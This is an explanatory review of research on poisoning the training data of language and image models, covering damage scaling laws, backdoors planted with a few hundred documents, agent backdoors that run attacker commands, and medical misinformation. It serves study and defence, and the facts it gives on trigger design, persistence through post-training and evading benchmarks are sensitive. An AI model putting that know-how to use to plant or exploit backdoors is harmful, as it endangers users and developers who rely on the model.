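The bound requires a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, and a language model's loss is not convex. Researchers therefore have to train language models on poisoned data to find out how they degrade. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) did this in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, using models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted ordinary text.

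The clean data came from C4, a large collection of web pages. The poison was a set of short chat exchanges in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger. In one series of runs the assistant replied with random characters, and in the other it replied with a French translation of an English document. The researchers kept all the clean documents and inserted exchanges at random places among them until the poison reached a chosen share of the tokens. They used higher poison rates than research on triggers, where a few hundred documents can be enough to make a trigger work, because they wanted to measure damage to the model's general accuracy.

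For every poison rate they compared the poisoned model with a clean model of the same size that had trained on the same number of tokens with the same schedule. They scored both on honest text that neither had seen:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1$$

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one has 21, $\Delta$ is 5%. In both series the damage rose with the poison rate and roughly followed a power law,

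$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of tokens. The exponent $a$ says how quickly harm shrinks as a developer removes poison. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the harm to a hundredth if $a$ is 2, to a tenth if $a$ is 1, and only to about a third if $a$ is 0.5. A low exponent therefore makes the last traces of poison more important.

Halder and colleagues found that the exponent varied with the size of the model and changed during training, and that it was usually not a whole number. It started near 1, then fell towards 0 in smaller models and rose in larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both $a$ and $C$ were higher for larger models.

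A larger model could still be less fragile at low poison rates. For example, if a hypothetical small model had $C=1$ and $a=0.8$ and a large one had $C=2$ and $a=1.1$, both would lose about 16% at a poison rate of 10% of tokens. At 0.1%, the small model would lose 0.4% and the large one only 0.1%. Training length also complicates the paper's comparison between sizes, because its largest model trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the paper's own formula gives.

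The clean models are also not quite matched controls, because both models in each pair trained on the same total number of tokens. At a poison rate of 10%, the poisoned model therefore trained on 10% less clean text than its partner. A small shortage of clean text should itself reduce accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, which would move the measured exponent towards 1 whatever the poison contained.

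The trigger probably made the poison less harmful. Suppose every poisoned example in the one-number model carried a visible flag and the model had a second weight for flagged inputs. Training would set the second weight to 10, leave $\theta$ at 0 and do no harm to ordinary predictions. A language model can likewise learn to produce gibberish only after the trigger. The remaining damage is indirect, and may occur because the model uses part of its capacity and training to learn the poison. Gibberish scattered through ordinary text without a trigger might do more harm at the same poisoning rate.

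### Why smooth theory gives an exponent of 2

The one-number model has an exponent of exactly 2. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for a very wide class of models with any number of weights. Their proof has three main assumptions:

1. The training loss is a mixture, $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the loss on honest data plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on poisoned data.
2. Both losses are smooth enough to write as power series near the clean solution $\theta_0$.
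3. The clean solution sits at the bottom of a proper bowl, for both training and test loss, with no direction in which the floor is flat.

Poison adds a small extra slope at $\theta_0$, which pushes the weights away until the curvature of the bowl pushes back equally hard. Let $g$ be the difference between the slopes of the poisoned and honest losses at $\theta_0$, and $H$ the curvature of the honest training loss. The weights move by

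$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g$$

The move is proportional to the poison rate. The test loss has no slope at $\theta_0$, so its increase depends on the square of the move:

$$\text{increase in clean loss} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

where $G$ is the curvature of the test loss. In the one-number model $g = -10$ and $H = G = 1$, which gives back the move of $10\varepsilon$ and the loss of $50\varepsilon^2$.

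A power series has only whole-number exponents, so no model that meets these assumptions can follow a law like $\varepsilon^{1.3}$ as the poison rate approaches zero. If the measured exponents really are fractional, at least one of the assumptions must fail for language models.

### How rare examples change the exponent

Halder and colleagues' proposed explanation begins with the error that clipping introduces. We now assume that the honest values in the one-number model vary and that the model has to learn their average. We also assume that these values have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible. The chance that a value exceeds $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$. With $q=2$, one value in a hundred is above 10 and one in ten thousand is above 100.

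With $q = 2$, clipping the data at $\tau$ now makes the average too low by $1/\tau$. An attacker who places his examples as far down as the limit allows lowers it by roughly another $\varepsilon\tau$. Raising the limit preserves more of the rare honest values but lets the poisoned examples shift the average further. The total error, $1/\tau + \varepsilon\tau$, is smallest when $\tau = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

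At a poison rate of 1% of examples, the best limit is 10, the error is 0.2 and the clean loss is 0.02. At 10%, the best limit is about 3.2, the error is 0.63 and the clean loss is 0.2. Ten times as much poison now raises the loss tenfold, rather than a hundredfold as before. The exponent drops from 2 to 1 because the best limit changes with the poison rate, which breaks the smooth relation that the proof requires. For other tails, the same calculation gives an exponent of $2 - 2/q$, which approaches 2 as the tail gets lighter and $q$ grows.

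They then solved a larger model exactly. It has many weights, each training example carries information about only one of them, and the sizes of the honest examples have a heavy tail. The exponent depends on how many honest examples there are for each weight:

| Tail $q$ | Exponent, few examples per weight | Harm from 10 times the poison | Exponent, many examples per weight | Harm from 10 times the poison |
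|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | × 2.7 | 0.67 | × 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | × 3.2 | 1.00 | × 10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | × 4.0 | 1.33 | × 22 |
| 4 | 0.67 | × 4.6 | 1.50 | × 32 |

When each weight has many examples, poison reaches every weight, but honest data dilutes it. Each weight moves by about $\varepsilon\tau$, and the harm is the square of that. When each weight has only a few examples, most weights receive no poison. The rest have too little honest data to offset even one poisoned example, so they move by about $\tau$. The harm is then proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^2$, which is far more than $(\varepsilon\tau)^2$ at low poison rates. SpamBayes had the same weakness with rare words such as "mezzanine". Simulations of the solved model agreed with both formulas for $q$ from 1.5 to 4.

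### From the solved model to real language models

This does not prove that heavy tails caused the exponents in the language models. Nobody clips a language model's training examples at a carefully chosen level, but Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training has a similar effect.

Training a model adjusts its weights faster in directions where the loss curves steeply than in directions where the curve is shallow. After training for a time $T$, the model has learned the directions where the curvature $\lambda$ is large enough that $\lambda T$ is well above 1, and has hardly started on the rest. Stopping at $T$ therefore limits the influence of the shallow directions. Longer training lets the model learn more of the weak signals in the clean data, but it also gives the poisoned data more time to shift the weights in those shallow directions.

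The researchers also assume that shallow directions are common enough to form a heavy tail. They tested this on a single model with 168 million parameters after 3 billion tokens of training. They found a tail of the right kind, although their numerical method was unreliable in parts of the range. Their other assumptions are that the unlearned honest signal and the influence of the poison both follow power laws across these directions, and that training happened to last about as long as the two effects take to balance. They present the link as a hypothesis for later work to establish.

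There is a simpler way to get a fractional exponent. Developers stop training before a model reaches the bottom of the bowl, so the test loss still has some slope, and a small push from the poison does harm in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The formula that Halder and colleagues derive for language models contains several terms of this kind plus one in $\varepsilon^2$. All the models on one of their curves have trained for the same time, so the formula reduces to

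$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx A\varepsilon + B\varepsilon^2$$

If $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, the damage is 1.1% at a poison rate of 1% and 20% at a rate of 10%. A power law through those points has an exponent of 1.26, although the formula contains no fractional exponents. Over a limited range of poison rates, such a sum can be hard to tell apart from a true power law. Halder and colleagues consider the linear term but argue that it can't explain the exponents of their larger models. However, in their own explanation of a fractional exponent, they compare different poison rates after different lengths of training, which is not how they trained the models.

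The sum also can't produce an exponent below 1 if $A$ and $B$ are positive, so it doesn't explain why the exponent fell towards 0 in the smaller models. The theory gives an exponent of 0 only if training gets longer as the poison rate falls. A more ordinary explanation would be that the harm levels off as it nears its maximum.

For now, the measurements are therefore more useful than the explanation. They show that ordinary text prediction gets steadily worse as gibberish takes up more of the training text, and that the rate of decline depends on the model and the stage of training. They do not cover very low rates, such as 0.01% of tokens. Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not extend that far, because the other exponent of their solved model applies when the poison rate is small enough.

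### When bad data does little harm

Neural networks can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still got more than 90% of test images right.

Simple counting explains much of this. Suppose an image of a 3 appears once with its correct label and 100 times with a random one. The random labels include each of the ten digits about ten times, so the image is labelled "3" about 11 times and every other digit about 10 times. The correct label is still the most common, but a network needs a great many images to detect such a small lead reliably, and in experiments networks did need more data as the noise increased. An attacker would instead choose a single wrong label, such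 as "8", for every copy he added, and would need only two wrong labels for each correct one to make "8" the clear majority.

Deliberately poisoned data can also do surprisingly little harm. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programmers who poison their own published code so that companies gain nothing from training on it without permission. The researchers further trained DeepSeek-Coder, a language model for programming with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100,000 short Java functions, then measured how many of 164 programming tasks it solved at the first attempt.

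The tests covered four older poisoning methods, which break the code's syntax, splice in pieces of other programs, scramble variable names, or reverse the meaning of comments. Reversing the meaning of comments had no significant effect at any poison rate. The other three methods had a noticeable effect only when every function in the training set was poisoned. When 50% of the functions were poisoned, the model still learned enough from the data to improve.

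That result depends on which model the poisoned models are compared with. Xiao and colleagues mainly used the original model before the extra training, since a programmer who wants to deter copying succeeds only if the training brings no benefit. The original model solved 31% of the tasks, and training on clean functions raised this to 38%. By their comparison, a poisoned model that solved 34% would be a failure for the poisoner, even though it would have lost more than half of the improvement from clean data.

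Their own method, which inserts short fragments of valid code that have no effect when the program runs, was much stronger. With 10% of functions poisoned this way, the model solved about 33 tasks (20%), compared with about 62 after clean training. The same poisoning also lowered the score of a larger model, CodeLlama-7B, from 31% to 23%. On a different set of programming problems, the DeepSeek model's score fell from 41% to 16%.

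In a further test, Xiao and colleagues took fragments from the same pool and put them inside branches of the program that never run:

| Training data | Share of functions poisoned | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 31% |
| Clean functions | 0% | 38% |
| Fragments in code that runs | 10% | 20% |
| Fragments in branches that never run | 1% | 37% |
| Fragments in branches that never run | 10% | 38% |
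| Fragments in branches that never run | 50% | 34% |
| Fragments in branches that never run | 100% | 35% |

Poisoning every function in this way lowered accuracy by only three points, or about five tasks, while poisoning a tenth as many functions lowered it by 18 points when the fragments were in code that runs. The researchers conclude that the poisoning does harm by teaching the model to put useless fragments among the instructions a function needs. The condition that keeps a branch from running may also act as a marker, like the flag in the one-number model, so that the model learns to keep these fragments separate from everything else.

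The share of bad data therefore doesn't predict the harm well unless the content of the data is also known. The stage of training may matter too. The model learned from these functions last, and Xiao and colleagues leave open whether the method would work when a developer trains a model from scratch on a huge dataset.

The stronger poison was also hard to remove. DeCoMa, the best of the cleaning tools tested, found 54% of the poisoned functions but reduced the poison rate only from 10% to 8.2%, which implies that it also discarded about 43% of the harmless functions. Another tool, KillBadCode, found 41% of the poisoned functions and left a rate of 7.9%, which implies that it discarded about a quarter of the harmless ones. Models trained on the remaining data still solved fewer tasks than the original model did before it was trained on any of the data.

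## A few hundred documents that damage answers to certain prompts

In Halder and colleagues' experiments, gibberish did more general damage as its share of the training text grew. An attacker who only wants to spoil answers to prompts containing a trigger needs far less poisoned text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough, even when both the model and its training text were 20 times larger.

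### 250 documents at four model sizes

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, giving eight set-ups in total. For each set-up, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and they ran every combination three times.

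Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues gave it 300 openings from unpoisoned documents, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of the text it wrote next. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, so gibberish scores high. They treat a rise of 50 after the trigger as visible damage.

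With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 500 it also rose by more than 200, but 100 documents did not work. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000:

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
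| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

This harm is targeted and narrow. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text, so a user who never typed it would notice nothing. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, since any nonsense counts as success. The largest model was far smaller than frontier models. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's filters.

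The results also do not support the claim that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training, but they did test how well other backdoors survive further training on clean data. In one experiment, they started with a half-pre-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Further fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

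Training against the planted behaviour itself also removed a backdoor much faster. A poisoned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to answer in German after a trigger. Training it on 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write such examples.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

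In SpamBayes, a larger inbox protected words like "mezzanine" that legitimate mail also used. It would not protect a word that appears in no legitimate message. After 101 hostile messages, that word's spam score would be 0.995 whether the inbox held ten thousand messages or ten million. A rare trigger is similar, because adding clean text that doesn't contain the trigger does not weaken what the model has learned about it.

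The one-number model with a second weight for flagged inputs behaves in the same way. Call that weight $\varphi$ and let the trigger be the flag, so that training on honest documents leaves $\varphi$ unchanged. Suppose each poisoned document moves $\varphi$ a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance towards the value the attacker wants. After $p$ poisoned documents, $\varphi$ has covered

$$1-(1-\eta)^p$$

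of the distance. The number of honest documents does not appear in the formula. If $\eta$ is 1%, $\varphi$ covers 63% of the distance after 100 documents, 92% after 250 and 99% after 500. A behaviour that shows only above 80% would then fail with 100 documents and succeed with 250. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fixed count can act as a threshold.

The formula also implies that an attacker needs more poison when training takes smaller steps. Souly and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. When they cut the learning rate, which sets the step size, to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. But a real language model has no weight reserved for the trigger, so clean training shifts weights that the backdoor also uses, which may be why the effect faded in their tests.

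The constant count probably isn't due to larger models learning more from each example and so making up for the dilution by extra clean data. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text varied the clean data fourfold without changing the size of the model, and the poison worked about equally well. In the Pythia experiments, which also kept the model the same, success at poison rates from 0.1% to 5% depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

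Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In each case, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time. A formula they fitted to these results implies that making the data set 100 times larger adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so it is safer to rely on the measured range.

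An attacker doesn't need a trigger phrase if the honest data has no examples of a particular task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 honest examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples from a different task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned answers mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a year or country. They made up only 1% of the examples, but the data included no honest examples of that task.

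Across all the variants Sun and colleagues tried, the attacker's content appeared in 39% of the poems on average, and for 11 of the 12 models the rate exceeded 70% in the model's most vulnerable variant. On other tasks it appeared in about 0.5% of answers. Scores on three standard benchmarks differed from those of the original models by one point on average, a difference that includes any effect of fine-tuning on clean data. Training went through the data six times, repeating each poisoned example. A stray year in a poem is a mild harm, but the experiment shows that poison triggered by ordinary requests can leave a model's other answers almost unchanged.

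### Few images for each concept

Unlike a rare trigger, a common word has a meaning that the model learns from clean data. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied how much this protects text-to-image models. Their tool, also called Nightshade, lets artists alter their own pictures to discourage companies from training on them without permission. The altered pictures look normal to people, but a model that trains on enough of them might draw a cat when a user asks for a dog.

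These models train on huge collections of images, but few of the images concern any one subject. Shan and colleagues examined LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images. Only 0.1% of the captions contained the word "dog", and more than 92% of nouns appeared in fewer than 0.04% of captions.

The researchers trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, with new images. To measure the poisoning's success, they generated 1,000 pictures of the target concept with each poisoned model and used an image classifier to count how many showed something else. With clean models, less than 8% did.

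It took about 1,000 pictures of cats with captions about dogs to make the models fail more than 90% of the time. Nightshade needed far fewer images. The models failed 70–80% of the time with 50 of them and more than 84% of the time with 200. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary in pose, background and caption, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. The researchers made the poisoned images as consistent as possible so that they would all change the model in the same way.

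In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the number of honest images related to the concept, and averaged about 2% of them. At that rate, an attacker would need 100 poisoned images for a concept with 5,000 related honest images, and 4,800 for one with 240,000. More training data therefore offers protection when it concerns the same subject, but almost none of it concerns a rare trigger. Halder and colleagues' theory of sparse data likewise predicts the most harm where honest examples are few.

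The 2% figure does not apply to updates of an existing model. The three existing models had already been trained on nearly a million images related to each concept, on average, but 200 poisoned images in an update still had a strong effect. The update came last and contained few clean images of the target. Later training on clean images did little to repair the damage. After 500 poisoned images and then 200,000 clean ones, Stable Diffusion 2 still failed 84% of the time.

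Removing half of the poisoned images doesn't help much when so few are enough for the attack to work. Shan and colleagues tried a filter that discards images with an unusually high training loss. It caught 47% of 300 poisoned images and wrongly rejected 10% of the clean ones. With the remaining 159 poisoned images, the attack's success rate stayed within five points of what it was without the filter.

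The harm also spread to related concepts. With 100 poisoned images aimed at one concept in its training data, Stable Diffusion XL failed on 76% of requests for the most closely related concepts, such as "puppy" when the target was "dog". For distant concepts the failure rate was 5%, no higher than in a clean model.

Shan and colleagues then tested whether many such attacks together could damage a model in general. They poisoned up to 500 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 images for each, and scored the model's pictures for ordinary prompts in two ways. The alignment score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. FID measures how much the generated pictures as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better.

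| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned images | Share of the update | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

The pictures became visibly worse even for prompts that no attack had targeted, such as "a person" or "a painting". This is general degradation, but it took a lot of poison. The shares in the table assume that the update contained 100,000 clean images, as the paper's main text says, but the appendix gives 50,000, which would raise the share for 250 concepts from a fifth to a third. The model trained from scratch is better evidence for the claim, because it suffered similar damage when 500 concepts were poisoned, which works out to about 5% of its training images.

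### What survives post-training

A backdoor planted in pre-training matters to chatbot users only if it survives the training that turns the model into a chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, hundreds of times the amount that Souly and colleagues used. Most of the poison was invented chats with a trigger in the user's message.

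They then post-trained the models on clean data with two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation teaches it to favour the better of two answers. Clean models of the same sizes went through the same stages as controls.

Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards:

- Gibberish: the poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without it, their answers had about the same perplexity as those of the clean models.
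- Repeating the prompt: after the trigger, the model copied out the text it had been given, which could expose confidential instructions. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did in response to a hand-written request designed to extract the prompt.
- Biased comparisons: the models favoured a chosen product or a false claim about which of two things was larger or older. This attack had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject.
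- Complying with harmful requests: the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than the clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

The gibberish attack also persisted when poisoned text made up 0.001% of tokens, or a million tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't separate the effect of the amount of poisoned text from the effect of its share of the training data. Their models were also undertrained, on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the usual training run for this family of models. The clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. The researchers suggest that the harmful-request backdoor may have failed because their models were too weak to learn it, so the failure doesn't prove that post-training would remove it from a stronger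 model.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated two of the attacks with longer training. To save computing time, they ran ten unrelated experiments in a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens, of which 235 million (0.11%) were poison. They report that both the gibberish and the prompt-repeating backdoors worked again, and that the model leaked a much larger share of its prompts when the trigger was present. The other nine experiments could have affected the result, but a separate test found that interactions between experiments were negligible. The main results concern the pre-trained model, so they are better evidence that models learn these backdoors than that the backdoors survive post-training.

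### A backdoor in a model that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to agents, which are models that act on a computer as well as write text. A wrong output from an agent can do more harm because the computer carries it out. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that would download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

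The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. The first two were the stages that Zhang and colleagues used, and the third was reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for solving command-line tasks.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur in that company's ordinary work. They gave each finished agent about 1,000 prompts with the trigger, ran each prompt 32 times, and counted a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once:

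| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are much higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% over 32 attempts would mean about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% would mean about 0.3%. The true averages are higher if some prompts are more vulnerable than others. Measuring success over 32 attempts is still reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger many times, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

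Post-training barely weakened the stronger backdoor. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. All the models trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so extra poison can't explain why the larger ones had higher success rates. Whether the trend continues up to the size of frontier models is unknown.

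The results in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Invented chats like those of Zhang and colleagues were much less effective, with rates of 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the rare string in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats in post-training overwrite a learned response pattern but don't correct something the model has learned as a fact.

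Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and clean models never produced it. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the post-training, they chose the right program for a command-line task 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

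The attack became far weaker when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison rate for the largest model with the rare-string trigger. They did one training run at each rate. At 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 documents, the success rate was 20%. At 0.01% it was 0.8%, and at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, a slight rise that the researchers put down to chance. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, but the model produced the harmful command on only about 14 of 1,000 prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. A few hundred documents can be enough for a very simple behaviour, but may not be enough for a more complicated one that also has to survive post-training.

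## False statements in training and the decisions built on them

A false statement about vaccines in the training data can affect anyone who asks the model about vaccines, whereas a backdoor harms nobody until its trigger appears. Honest text on the same subject can offset the false statement, but little or no honest text contains a rare trigger. If the model repeats the false statement anyway, the harm can go beyond one wrong answer, because people and programs use a model's answers to make decisions.

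### A million tokens about vaccines

Researchers at New York University tested this with medical advice by training models on altered versions of the Pile, a public collection of pre-training text (Alber et al., 2025, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Nature Medicine). They chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, according to the technology news site TechSpot. About 4.5% of the Pile's documents mention these topics. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the misinformation. One example from NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, is a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

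In the first tests, researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information in one field with misinformation. The models repeated it on the targeted topics and also gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

The researchers then used less and less poison. Their best-known result, quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, is that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The poison, 0.001% of all tokens, consisted of 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost $5 to generate. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe the test of harm as a blinded clinical review, in which the reviewers did not know which model had written a passage.

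The effect is modest, though "4.8 percent" is ambiguous. If it means percentage points, about one more passage in 20 was harmful; if it means a relative increase, a model that wrote harmful passages 5% of the time would now do so 5.24% of the time. Carew, a physician who summarised the paper for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about once in 26 experiments if the poison had no effect. TechSpot adds that more than 7% of answers were wrong at this poison rate, but that figure does not measure the damage because clean models also make mistakes.

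The poison was also more concentrated than a rate of 0.001% suggests. If the 60 topics shared that 4.5% equally, each would fill 0.075% of the Pile, and the misinformation would be a little over 1% of the text on a single topic. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, but they did not carry it out. The estimate keeps the poison rate constant, which is reasonable for vaccines because, unlike the rare triggers Souly and colleagues used, vaccines appear in more honest text as a collection grows.

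The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Prompt engineering and instruction tuning after training did not fix the problem.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues' defence checks the model's output rather than its training data. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relationship, such as a drug and the disease it treats. An algorithm finds the medical terms in an answer, compares the phrases with the graph and flags likely misinformation. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that the defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content and that 81.3% of its flags were correct.

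The second figure depends on how much of the tested material was harmful. If half of it was, the check would catch 919 of every 1,000 harmful passages and wrongly flag about 211 of every 1,000 harmless ones. A hospital's model might produce only 50 harmful answers in 1,000. At the same error rates, the check would catch 46 of them and wrongly flag about 200 of the 950 harmless answers, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. A doctor who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore the flags.

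The check can catch wrong answers whatever their cause, including ordinary hallucinations and errors from documents the model read while answering. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes hostile text in such documents as often a more pressing problem than poisoned training data for systems that search for documents. But the model stays poisoned, so every answer needs checking, and the graph has to be reliable. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt such graphs through the medical literature used to build them.

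### Bad advice in fine-tuning

Much larger effects are possible when the poison arrives in fine-tuning. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on answers to real patient notes. The poisoned answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans. For each poisoned model there was a matched control, fine-tuned on sound answers. The table shows how often four of the models recommended a vaccine:

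| Model | Before fine-tuning | After sound answers | After poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 99.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% | 100% | 13% |
| Llama-2 13B | 26% | 94% | 2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 8% | 87% | 2% |

The last row shows how much the measured effect depends on the baseline. Llama-2 70B rarely recommended vaccines to begin with, so the poison seems to have lowered its score by only 5 points compared with the original model, but by 84 points compared with the matched control.

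These attacks used a lot of poisoned data, so they provide little evidence about what a few bad examples would do. Yang and colleagues found that the harm grew with the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data, and for some scans it levelled off only at about 75%.

They also compared poisoned and clean versions of GPT-4o on three medical benchmarks and called the differences negligible, which is roughly right, though two of the nine gaps are larger than sampling error would normally produce. The model that discouraged vaccines scored 69.9% on one benchmark, against 73.6% for its control, and the model that recommended dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on another, against 67.7%. The versions that ordered unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than their control on all three. A reader could not tell from these scores that a model had mostly stopped recommending vaccines.

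*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers directly edited 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and tested 1,025 of them. The model repeated the false facts but still performed well on other biomedical tasks, which shows that a false fact need not disturb the rest of what a model has learned. Because the experiment used no poisoned data, it did not test how easily training could have the same effect.

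### Guess the Capital

All of these studies measure the poison's effect by what a model writes when asked about the subject. Tian and Rizoiu also measured decisions that depend on the answer. They further trained eight language models on short statements about countries and their capitals. They trained the poisoned version of each model on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained its matched control on the same number of statements, in the same positions and with the same wording, but with the correct capital, which is Paris in this example.

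Each model then played a game that its training had not included. A board shows eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model answers seven questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of these cities. A fixed rule then picks the capital using only these answers, so a different pick can only come from different answers.

The questions are arranged so that any two cities call for different answers to exactly four of them. Here are three cities from an invented board of this kind, with one possible set of answers from a model:

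| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the capital is Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| If the capital is Berlin | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | 5 |
| If the capital is Oslo | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | 5 |
| The model's answers | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | |

The rule picks the city whose row matches the most answers. If the model answers every question correctly, Paris gets seven matches and every other city gets three. After one mistake, Paris still has six matches and no other city has more than four, so a single error never changes the pick.

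On the four questions that separate Paris from Berlin (2, 3, 6 and 7), the model in the table gives Berlin's answer twice and Paris's answer twice. This produces a three-way tie, which the rule breaks using the model's confidence in its answers. If the model also got question 4 wrong, Oslo would win with six matches, although no training statement had linked Oslo to France.

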